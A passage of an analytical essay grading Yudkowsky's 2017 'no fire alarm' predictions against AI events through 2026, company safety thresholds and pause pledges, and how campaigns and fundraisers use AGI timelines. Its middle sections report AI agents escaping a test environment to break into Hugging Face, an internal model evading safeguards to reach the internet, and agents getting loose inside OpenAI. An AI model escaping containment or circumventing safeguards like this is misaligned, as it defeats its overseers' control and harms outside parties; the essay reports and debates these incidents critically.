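A group that starts ten years late loses almost nothing in the 500-year case, but it loses more at either end of that range. At the low end, it could still reasonably delay expensive work if it expected its savings or knowledge to grow by a few per cent a year, while at the high end hardly any investment would make up for the delay. Anyone who calls AGI urgent therefore has to say where in the range they stand and why.

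The true figure could also lie outside the range, because forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction. In 2020, Metaculus users would have given a much lower chance of AGI by 2032 than they do now, and they may have to revise their forecast by as much again, in either direction.

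## What has happened since 2017

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky made five predictions specific enough to grade. Most describe what people will see shortly before AGI arrives, and nobody knows whether that period has begun. Each prediction therefore gets two grades, one assuming AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and one assuming it is at least ten years away.

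| Prediction | AGI by the end of 2028 | AGI at least ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| There will be no agreed sign ten, five or two years ahead | Held | Undecided |
| People will stay about as uncertain as in 2017 until very near the end | Partly failed | Held so far |
| Heads of major AI groups will still be mocking the worry when AGI is almost complete | Mostly failed | Undecided |
| Sceptics will still be pointing out that AI cannot write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation | Failed | Failed |
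| Any public panic will rest on bad reasoning and have nothing to do with real timelines | Mostly failed | Partly held |

### The five predictions

No event since 2017 has produced general agreement on how many years away AGI is. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an introductory article, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since managed them, by the article's account, but most people did not conclude that AGI was close. The article says a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow. No such agreement existed when AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and forecasts of AGI remained decades apart.

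If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, the ten-year and five-year marks fell in 2018 and 2023, and the two-year mark is December 2026. In that case, Yudkowsky was right that there would be no agreed sign at any of the three. If AGI arrives in 2045, the ten-year mark is still nine years away, and an agreed sign could yet appear.

His prediction about uncertainty looks weaker if AGI is near. He allowed that forecasts might get shorter, but he expected them to stay about as uncertain. Forecasts still disagree widely, which supports him, but the evidence available to well-informed people has changed a great deal. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. By September he was writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer,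 mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If he is right, the uncertainty began to lift at least a couple of years before AGI arrives, and the prediction holds only if "very near the end" can include that period. If AGI is decades away, recent progress may come to look like AlphaGo, impressive and hard to interpret.

So the arrival of AGI in the next two years would vindicate Yudkowsky about signs and count against him about uncertainty.

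He expected that, until the last piece of AGI was in place, prestigious heads of AI research groups would keep publishing articles calling it foolish to worry. This forecast looked good for some years. In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". But Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support.

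Amodei himself is hard to classify. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he treats the risks as serious but warns against "doomerism", which he describes as quasi-religious thinking about them. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices rose to the top and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. These remarks are disparaging, but they aren't what Yudkowsky predicted, because Amodei was criticising the way people worried rather than worry itself. If AGI is far off, company heads' attitudes could change again before it arrives.

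Yudkowsky's prediction about papers and conversation has failed, regardless of when AGI comes. Most people now find it easy to have a sensible conversation with an AI. In 2025 a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference accepted a paper written by a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, though workshops have lower standards than the main conference. Sceptics shortly before AGI will need other examples of what AI cannot do. Yudkowsky deserves some leniency because he admitted that he had invented the scenario to be concrete, and his general point that sceptics will always find something missing has held up well.

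Yudkowsky made a related mistake that matters more: he thought that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be AGI. A reader later commented under the essay that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart to talk to, and asked whether it was therefore AGI or his perception was wrong. Few people thought it was AGI. A sign that Yudkowsky expected to come too late came years early, so he was wrong about the order in which signs would appear. But people disagreed about what the sign meant, as he would have predicted.

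Yudkowsky's remaining prediction was that any general panic would arise by coincidence from terrible reasoning. He expected a Hollywood film to set it off and people to focus on trivial dangers. The nearest thing to a panic so far began in early September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, says earlier warnings did not spread. He thinks the public became more receptive during the year, as people outside the industry heard about the July intrusion into Hugging Face and about new mathematical results from OpenAI.

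The fear followed real changes in what AI could do, not a film, and extinction is not a trivial danger. But a resignation adds little evidence about the risk, and Lambert thinks the story spread because "fear sells". If AGI turns out to be decades away, Yudkowsky could fairly say the alarm had little to do with the real date.

Some of the concern predated news of the intrusion. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, shows a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 11 July, five days before anyone outside the companies involved learned of the intrusion.

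### ChatGPT and the statements of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months millions of people had seen for themselves what language models could do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who was then founding his own AI company.

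In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

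Anyone who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish could now point to these statements. If embarrassment had been the main obstacle, as Yudkowsky's premise about hesitation implies, we would expect a good deal of action to have followed. The statements did lead to some, including new government institutes that test AI models. But the companies kept building larger systems, and in January 2025 Donald Trump revoked the main American executive order on AI safety.

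Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives another reason for not slowing down. He writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the old argument for delaying safety work, that early work is badly aimed, but Amodei had not delayed his own. He was the first-named author of one of the research agendas that Yudkowsky's essay cites as proof that there was useful work to do.

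In 2023, some people argued for saving a pause until AI was good enough to help with safety research, because even six months would then achieve a lot. Scott Alexander recalls this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, and thinks the time they were waiting for has come. He adds that waiting another year will always offer better AI to work with, but that at some point it will be too late. People who plan to pause "near the end" need a way to tell when that is, so they have the same problem as people waiting for a fire alarm.

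### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, but OpenAI took several days to notice, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" (Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Alexander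 noticed that Amodei's name appeared only after publication. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign, although his company's official account endorsed the letter. The heads of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had not signed either when Alexander wrote.

The letter did not commit anybody to slowing down, but OpenAI did stop some of its work. Altman said in an interview that the company had paused training after the intrusion, and in August OpenAI gave details. It had suspended for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September another internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, in Business Standard, says this pause hurt the company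 competitively. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the intrusion, in which the agents showed no concern for the limits of their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, with greater abilities, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

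- Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check what it does.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need governments.

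Trump was unenthusiastic. Romero quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Axios reported in September that he thought a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Yet the US and Chinese governments agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety.

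On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both went further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model until at least January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also covered the delay. Yicai's Chinese business news report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) says Anthropic was moving more than 100 extra staff to safety-related projects and had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

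### Those who were not alarmed

Many people thought the intrusion meant little. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, collected three arguments for this view from readers who replied to him online. Some called it a marketing stunt to show investors how powerful OpenAI's models were. Some said there was nothing to fear because software has no intentions. Others said the models were only repeating hacker stories from their training data.

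The marketing theory is the easiest to test. Alexander argues that a company is unlikely to invent an incident that makes it stop training its own models. He says he will admit he was wrong if it emerges that OpenAI had to rearrange its computers anyway. Commercial motives are more plausible later in the year. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's November announcement came eleven days after the company listed its shares, having raised $81.3 billion. Strict rules could also protect the companies that are already ahead, but delaying a product is an expensive way to market it.

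As Newton says, the arguments about intentions and training data are mostly irrelevant, because a company suffers the same loss from a break-in whatever caused it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a better version of the objection. She rejected the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" because they confuse autonomy with a faulty reward on a task the models had been told to do. In her view, OpenAI had an engineering problem, and the intrusion is little evidence about machines with goals of their own. Even if she is right, there is still reason to worry, because companies will presumably keep making engineering mistakes with more capable systems.

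In Alexander's account, Tyler Cowen took some comfort from the limited damage. Alexander replies by describing a hurricane whose outermost cloud brings only light rain to your town. The rain should convince you that the hurricane is real, but you can infer almost nothing from its lightness about what is coming. The comparison is useful but limited, because we know from many hurricanes that the wind gets stronger towards the centre, and we have no such record for AI. The disagreement between Cowen and Alexander is about whether later incidents will be much worse.

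Even people who are very worried about AI drew different lessons. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, suspected that OpenAI had not trained some of the models to behave safely. If so, the intrusion couldn't show that such training fails. He feared that his own side would claim too much and "look foolish when more evidence comes out".

### Common knowledge, partial agreement or smoke

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, subtitled *AI #179 Part 2* (July 2026) "Hearing The Fire Alarm". But he had been worried about AI for years, and a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense has to work on people who were not already worried.

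The employees' letter came closest to doing that, at least inside the industry. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the AI publication Transformer, explained why in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints. In his view, the companies all think AI may become very dangerous soon and that society isn't ready. Each also thinks that stopping alone would hurt it badly and achieve nothing, because its competitors would carry on. If every company would stop provided the others did, the problem becomes much easier, but only once they know this about each other. Hashim thinks the letter's main purpose was to create that common knowledge. Alexander adds that everyone inside these companies learned from the letter that their bosses approve of wanting a slowdown.

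This resembles the class in which every student privately knew the instructor would be late. After July, an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic could say that AI was moving too fast without much risk of ridicule, and could see that colleagues knew it too. Yudkowsky wrote that there would never be a time before the end when people could talk about AGI being imminent without fear of looking stupid. That time seems to have come for a few thousand people in the leading American companies, which counts against him unless AGI is very close.

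The companies' common knowledge is limited, though. They know that their rivals *say* they favour slowing down under the right conditions, but not whether they would do it. Alexander gives a 30% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter themselves and used safety groups to make it look spontaneous. Hashim notes that agreement among American companies leaves the harder problem of China, where nobody knows how the companies see the risk.

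Everybody in a burning building knows where the exit is, but people disagree about what to do about AI, as they did about what to do after Hiroshima. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legal speed limits instead. Nate Soares of MIRI dismissed the employees' letter as too little, too late. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls even the best of Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

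There is even less agreement outside the industry, and no public statement has settled when AGI will arrive. The intrusion was evidence that current safeguards can fail and that AI agents have become good at breaking into computers. It was ambiguous evidence about the date of AGI, because someone who expects AGI in 2050 can accept every established fact about the intrusion without changing that forecast.

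### Etzioni's canaries

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would propose a convincing fire alarm. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to do so in a February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review. He compared early signs of human-level AI to the canaries miners once used to detect gas. His examples included self-driving cars, AI doctors and AI that formulates its own learning problems. He thought people would have ample time to prepare once one of these arrived.

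| Canary | What has happened | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI formulates its own learning problems | AI systems do a growing share of AI research, but people still choose most of the goals | Partly |
| Self-driving cars | Waymo sells rides without a driver in several American cities | Yes there, not everywhere |
| AI doctors | A Google system beat family doctors in text consultations with actors playing patients, but it doesn't practise alone | Partly |

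The evidence is strongest for self-driving cars. Waymo's own researchers report that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. But the cars run only where the company has prepared for them, so someone could still deny that this canary has collapsed by citing places they don't drive, such as snowy country roads.

Whether AI can formulate its own learning problems is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree. Business Standard describes an Anthropic model that improved designs for quantum circuits by proposing a design, getting a score from an automated evaluator, and trying again without human help. But people chose the task and built the evaluator. Etzioni's sign called for AI to do that part too, since he thought it was where people did most of the work in successes like AlphaGo.

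He left the Turing test off his list because he thought that by the time a machine passed it, human-level AI would already have arrived. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and the language model GPT-4.5 picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A longer test with expert judges would be harder to pass. Still, as with Yudkowsky's remark about conversation, a sign expected only once human-level AI had arrived came before the signs meant to give warning of it.

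Etzioni also didn't say who should do what when a canary collapsed, or who would decide that it had. As far as anyone can tell, no company or government changed its plans because Waymo began to carry passengers, and by then most people saw driverless taxis as a transport service. This only weakly supports Yudkowsky, because the list did not meet the conditions for a useful trigger.

### Company thresholds as triggers

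AI companies' safety policies should be a better test, since they name both a warning sign and how the company will respond to it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. According to Platformer, the policy says OpenAI will then "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

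Some safety experts argued in July that the intrusion into Hugging Face already showed this ability. Newton asked OpenAI whether it agreed and got no answer. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it said Astra had reached that level. Two days later it began releasing to selected customers a version that refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. In early November, Yicai reported in a headline that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical.

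The trigger partly worked. OpenAI recognised the sign about six weeks after outsiders first said it had appeared, then delayed some work, added safeguards and restricted access to the most dangerous abilities. But a release came two days after the declaration, which would have surprised anyone who took "halt further development" to mean a long stop. The policy allows this because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. The threshold also concerns hacking, so passing it is no definite evidence of how close AGI is.

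Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it weakened that pledge before it had to act on it. In February 2026 it replaced the policy containing the pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Alexander himself makes an argument for the change: a careful company that stops alone may only let careless ones take the lead. He estimates that losing any single company would slow the field by less than 10%. But every company could have foreseen competition when it made its promises, and a pledge that lapses when a competitor is close is least likely to hold in the situation it was meant for.

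Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model, although it had removed its trigger and no pledge required the delay. Amodei says that no security incident or credible concern about one prompted the decision. OpenAI had kept a trigger but released a Critical model. Two cases can't show that written triggers are useless, and OpenAI might have done less without its policy. But the cases suggest that the beliefs of a company's leaders at the time matter at least as much as its earlier written commitments, which makes it harder to rely on plans made in advance.

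### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky generally expects institutions to mishandle warnings because of what he calls the law of continued failure. His example is a country that protects all its bank accounts with unencrypted nine-digit passwords. If a disaster exposes a hundred million of them, the country will not then adopt good security, because a country capable of good security would not have used such passwords. He allows an exception for institutions that already do most things right and fail at only one or two steps.

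His pessimism about how authorities will handle a late warning of AGI rests on this law. OpenAI's record in 2026 partly fits it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say that agents began getting loose inside the company in May, two months before the intrusion, and that the public learned only in August how serious it had been. In September, a model got past the company's safeguards again. Three similar failures in five months make it look very much as if OpenAI doesn't learn from them.

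Yet OpenAI's reaction grew stronger each time. It made a partial pause of two weeks in the summer and a much broader one in September, and in November it asked for limits that would bind its own future products. An organisation can keep having accidents while it gets better at responding to them, especially if its technology is changing quickly. Its response may still not be good enough, and the new safeguards have only been in place for a short time.

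The US government's response fits the law better. Trump rejected guardrails two months after the intrusion, and the accord he signed two weeks later has no legal force. In July, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create an emergency power to shut down AI systems. Mowshowitz thought it was a real attempt, but noted that it would permanently override state laws and would not require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level. Under the law, institutions may act after a warning but do not become competent, and much of this record could be read as confirming that. Still, Lotz reported in late November that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing, so it is too early to call the government's response a failure.

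Anthropic's record doesn't settle the matter. It has worked on safety since its founding, so Yudkowsky could count its November delay under his exception, or count the broken pledge as the failure he expected. The law is weak in this respect, because a bad response confirms it and a good response can be taken as evidence that the institution was competent all along. A counterexample would be an institution that neglected a danger for years and then, after a warning, took costly and effective action. Governments did roughly this when they limited CFCs after the discovery of the ozone hole, which is one reason to treat the law as a tendency with exceptions.

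Grace's account, in which concern grows in steps, fits the change in opinion since 2017 better. In 2023, outsiders and academics asked for a pause, and company heads agreed in a one-sentence statement that the danger was real but kept building. In 2026, the companies' chief scientists asked for help with slowing down, and then the companies slowed some of their work. Each group that spoke up made it less embarrassing for the next to do so. There were also setbacks, such as when Anthropic dropped its pledge and Trump revoked the 2023 order, but Grace never claimed that progress would be steady.

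Altman said the intrusion was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander finds this baffling, because Altman had read the arguments about AI risk for years. He has come to accept that most people won't believe in an obvious problem until it happens. He sees some hope in this, because people do pay attention once the problem arrives, and early, less serious incidents may give them a few extra chances.

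Grace and Yudkowsky could both be right, since concern can grow steadily while the response stays poor or comes too late. The slowest work Hashim lists is drafting a treaty that both the United States and China would sign and building the technology to verify it. Alexander argues that if people wait to start this work until they agree a slowdown is necessary, they will have waited too long.

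## How recruiters and fundraisers use the argument

Starting on a treaty before everyone agrees it is needed requires money and people willing to act on disputed evidence. Yudkowsky's argument is useful to any organisation looking for either, and his own employer published it first.

### The essay as an appeal

MIRI depends on donations, and Yudkowsky says that in its early years, when it had little money, some people kept meaning to give "next year". He adds that people who had given one year were likely to give the next, and he calls saying "later" addictive. He makes an exception for students who sensibly gave nothing until they had good jobs. Even so, he began telling students who meant to donate later to give about $5 every three months in the meantime. He advised them never to give the same amount, or to the same organisation, twice in a row, so that they would get used to deciding.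 The essay ends with a list of resources, including a job board, a fellowship and a call for research proposals.

A reader who finds the argument convincing can therefore apply for a job or a grant straight away. That doesn't make the argument wrong, because who pays Yudkowsky has no bearing on whether people will be able to dispute the signs of AGI, and readers can check most of his premises without trusting him. The appeal is also mild. He doesn't ask for a donation to MIRI, and anyone who followed his advice to students would give at least half of their donations to other organisations.

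His interest matters more where readers have to take his word, as with his accounts of the silent conference panel and the donors. Another weakness of the donor story is that some of those people may never have intended to give, since "next year" is a polite way to refuse a charity.

### Eight appeals

An *undated appeal* is a request for money, work or political action that calls AGI urgent but gives no year or probability. If people mainly used Yudkowsky's argument to excuse not giving dates, we would expect most appeals to be undated. We can check this roughly against eight appeals, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

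In December 2025, MIRI asked donors for $6 million to pay for public communication and for work on an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task (MIRI, 2025). MIRI also published *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, an article for policymakers.

Two examples come from PauseAI, a campaign group with branches in several countries. *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think* calls for an immediate pause. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore, who leads the group's American branch, urges people who worry about AI to spend less time discussing dates.

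The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and followed it with a statement in October 2025. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, more than 1,000 experts and public figures supported the statement. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a July 2026 essay in which Kokotajlo and his co-authors call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* gives his group's estimate of when superintelligence might arrive.

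The last two are individual warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, which Common Dreams reported in November 2026.

| Appeal | What it asks for | Year or probability | Says no warning will come? | What would make it less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, to donors | $6 million | None; "the next few years" may matter especially | No | Nothing stated |
| MIRI, to policymakers | Action to prevent superintelligence | Two or five years would be no surprise, more than 20 would | Yes | Nothing definite; progress could stall, but companies would try other methods |
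| PauseAI | An immediate pause | A "small chance" of months; cites forecasts for 2024 and 2026 | Not directly; says nobody knows when | Nothing stated |
| Elmore | Work that suits any timeline; support for a pause | None; the risk is already "too close" | No; the evidence is already sufficient | Knowing that it is safe to proceed |
| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence | "The coming decade", as the companies' aim | No | Scientific consensus that it is safe, and public support |
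| Kokotajlo's group | An international slowdown | One to ten years | None reported | None reported |
| Hinton | Action by Congress | "Maybe a year" left to act | None reported | None reported |
| Wang | A change of course by the industry | "The next year" | None reported | None reported |

The table lists eight prominent appeals in English whose case depends partly on timing. It leaves out the many requests for money that hardly mention when AGI will arrive. The last three rows follow press reports, which may omit conditions that the speakers gave elsewhere. Because the sample is small and not random, it can't show what share of all appeals are undated. Six of the eight give some kind of period or probability, which shows that dated appeals are easy to find. Only MIRI's article for policymakers makes Yudkowsky's argument outright.

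The two undated appeals are the ones aimed most directly at donors and people choosing what to work on. These readers would benefit most from a probability because they have to compare AI with other causes.

Some career advisers give dates. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people choose careers, published *The case for AGI by 2030*.

### What the dates mean

Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that humanity's actions over the next year will have great consequences. He was apparently reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's still unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Hinton warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

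Both men gave a deadline for action, which is different from a date for AGI. PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI*, a list of forecasts, gives Hinton's estimate for AGI or superintelligence as 2028 to 2053. He could believe this and still think Congress has only a year if he expects laws to take a long time to work and thinks the early end of his range is likely enough to plan for. A deadline therefore combines a forecast with a lead time, and listeners can't check either unless the speaker states them separately.

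The two warnings also have different implications for the speaker's own work. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no laboratory to slow down, but Wang runs one. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or even that the government should intervene, and described his proposal as a "milquetoast call" to proceed thoughtfully. A warning that doesn't commit the speaker to any action is weak evidence of what he believes, even if it includes a date.

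Other warnings that autumn gave a timeframe and a probability. CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Max Tegmark of MIT thought a completely unrestricted AI race would probably end in a loss of control within "the next few decades". Two people in the same report were not persuaded. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said today's systems were nowhere near people's general abilities, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said matching the full range of human skills would take years, if not decades.

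Fundraisers can also use numerical estimates to attract donors. In 2026 ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies for a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), published a plan titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. The group estimated the chance at about 30% with $500 million a year. According to a footnote, the probabilities came "mostly by gut feeling". One reader called the title clickbait. Another objected that the headline relied on forecasting skill for which the group had shown no track record. The reader who had first asked for such a record said that annual reports would be enough if they showed that the group's past forecasts of costs and results were usually accurate.

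One of the plan's authors replied that two of them had guessed independently and arrived at similar figures. He had first listed the main barriers to a ban and estimated the chance of getting past each, but worried that adding more barriers would lower the total arbitrarily, so he relied on intuition. ControlAI then changed the title. Publishing the number at least made clear how ambitious the plan was and let readers attack it, which they did. But it was the chance that a campaign would succeed, so donors can't use it to judge when superintelligence might come.

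Some fundraising appeals are urgent because of the organisation's own schedule. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought sought $3.9 million for research on the transition to superintelligence. It said money could be "unusually helpful at the moment" because it was in the middle of hiring and had strong candidates. MIRI's $1.6 million matching grant expired at midnight on 31 December. These are ordinary and legitimate reasons to give soon, but a reader who is already worried about AGI can easily mistake a fundraising deadline for one set by the technology.

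### The charge that urgency pays

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made the best-known version of this charge in her essay "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019). She argued that several pressures push people towards short timelines whatever the evidence. Companies and researchers attract money by saying AGI is near. Colleagues turn on scientists who publicly point out the limits of current methods. And people who expect AGI soon may keep their reasons secret because they think publishing them would speed up AI, which leaves nobody else able to check those reasons.

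She did not mean by "scam" that everyone involved was lying. She compared the situation to Bernie Madoff's fraud and said she didn't know how conscious Madoff was of deceiving people, but that a pyramid scheme works the same way regardless. She also admitted that she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for short timelines convincing. This concession matters because her account of incentives explains why people might believe in short timelines without good evidence, but it can't show that the evidence is bad.

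Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, later made a related criticism. In a survey of AI safety experts, he complained that the field put too much weight on fundraising and back-room deals. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he said outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust stated motives when acting on them has the same results as deliberately seeking power. His complaint applies even if everyone in the field is sincere, because outsiders see only the results.

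Scott Alexander objected in the comments on Taylor's essay that calling biased but honest reasoning a "scam" blurs an important difference. He also thought somebody could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards *long* timelines. Another commenter described a possible source of that bias, saying that many AI researchers remembered earlier collapses in excitement and funding, and so regarded long timelines as more scientific and respectable. In the discussion under *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, a PauseAI supporter suggested a more personal motive, which is that some people reject short timelines because they can't bear what these would mean for their own lives. The person he was addressing answered that he obviously couldn't prove he had no such bias. Nobody else could prove they were unbiased either, including people accused of exaggerating.

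Belief can also come before the financial interest. According to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, people who expect AGI soon are probably over-represented in AI safety, because that expectation is a reason to join. If someone took a job at MIRI because she was worried about AGI, her salary didn't cause the worry. That supports her sincerity, but it also gives outsiders another reason for caution, because polling the staff of such organisations will yield shorter timelines than the evidence alone would support.

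Predictions based on incentives have a mixed record. One person who commented on Taylor's essay in 2019 came back six years later to admit having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that "AI boosters", whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated it. Some readers of *The case for AGI by 2030* compared what companies say about AGI with the revenue they tell investors to expect. One noted that Anthropic expected $34.5 billion in 2027, a large sum but much less frightening than headlines about AGI by that year. That projection was too low. By the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters, Anthropic was already earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year. Anyone who had discounted the companies' optimism because they profited from it would have been wrong about their business, though not necessarily about AGI.

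False alarms also often hurt the people who raise them. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a critic who expects AI investment to crash hopes this will prompt soul-searching among effective altruists, who have funded much of the work on AI risk. He thinks a crash might also damage the credibility of what he calls the "imminent AGI narrative". A charity that wants to exist in ten years therefore has some reason not to exaggerate, though it has less reason if it sincerely expects AGI in three years.

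Ord argues that most people should not pick a side between short and long timelines, because the evidence supports a wide spread of dates. That is a good reason for a forecaster not to name a year, but the forecaster can still give probabilities, as Ord does.

Secrecy needn't prevent this either. A commenter on Taylor's essay suggested that people with reasons they won't share could publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their confidence depends on those reasons. Another warned against trusting unexplained confidence, using the Space Shuttle as an example. The American case for the Shuttle didn't make sense, so Soviet planners inferred that it must have a secret use and built a copy.

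### Honest uncertainty and convenient vagueness

Since motives are hidden, it is more useful to look at how an appeal handles uncertainty. In an honest appeal, the writer admits that AGI could come later than expected as well as sooner. MIRI's article for policymakers meets this standard, stating that neither superintelligence within a year nor a stall in language models' progress can be ruled out. A PauseAI recruiting flyer does worse. It answers the objection that dangerous AI is a very long way off with "predicting the future is hard!" That is true, but it would be an equally good reply to someone who said dangerous AI was close. The uncertainty is also lopsided in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, at least where Yudkowsky and Soares write that it may take another ten years or that a breakthrough may come tomorrow. Both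 possibilities are early compared with many experts' forecasts.

An honest appeal should also change when forecasts lengthen. It could have a later deadline, a lower stated probability, or a shift towards slower projects, without necessarily making a smaller request. Elmore disagrees. She thinks an intervention that depends on every new forecast is "probably too finicky to be working on in the first place", and that people should choose work that makes sense on any timeline. She has watched people abandon promising projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which turned out to be worse.

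Elmore is right about small revisions, but her proposal for an indefinite pause depends more on timing than she suggests. Each year of a pause deprives people of whatever useful products and discoveries they would otherwise have had. They would need the protection almost at once if dangerous AI is three years away, but if it is forty years away, they might go without those benefits for decades before the protection matters. A commenter told Elmore that careful forecasts had persuaded people in government to take AGI seriously, and that these forecasts sometimes give later dates than people mention at AI companies and Bay Area house parties. She answered that dates cause panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence.

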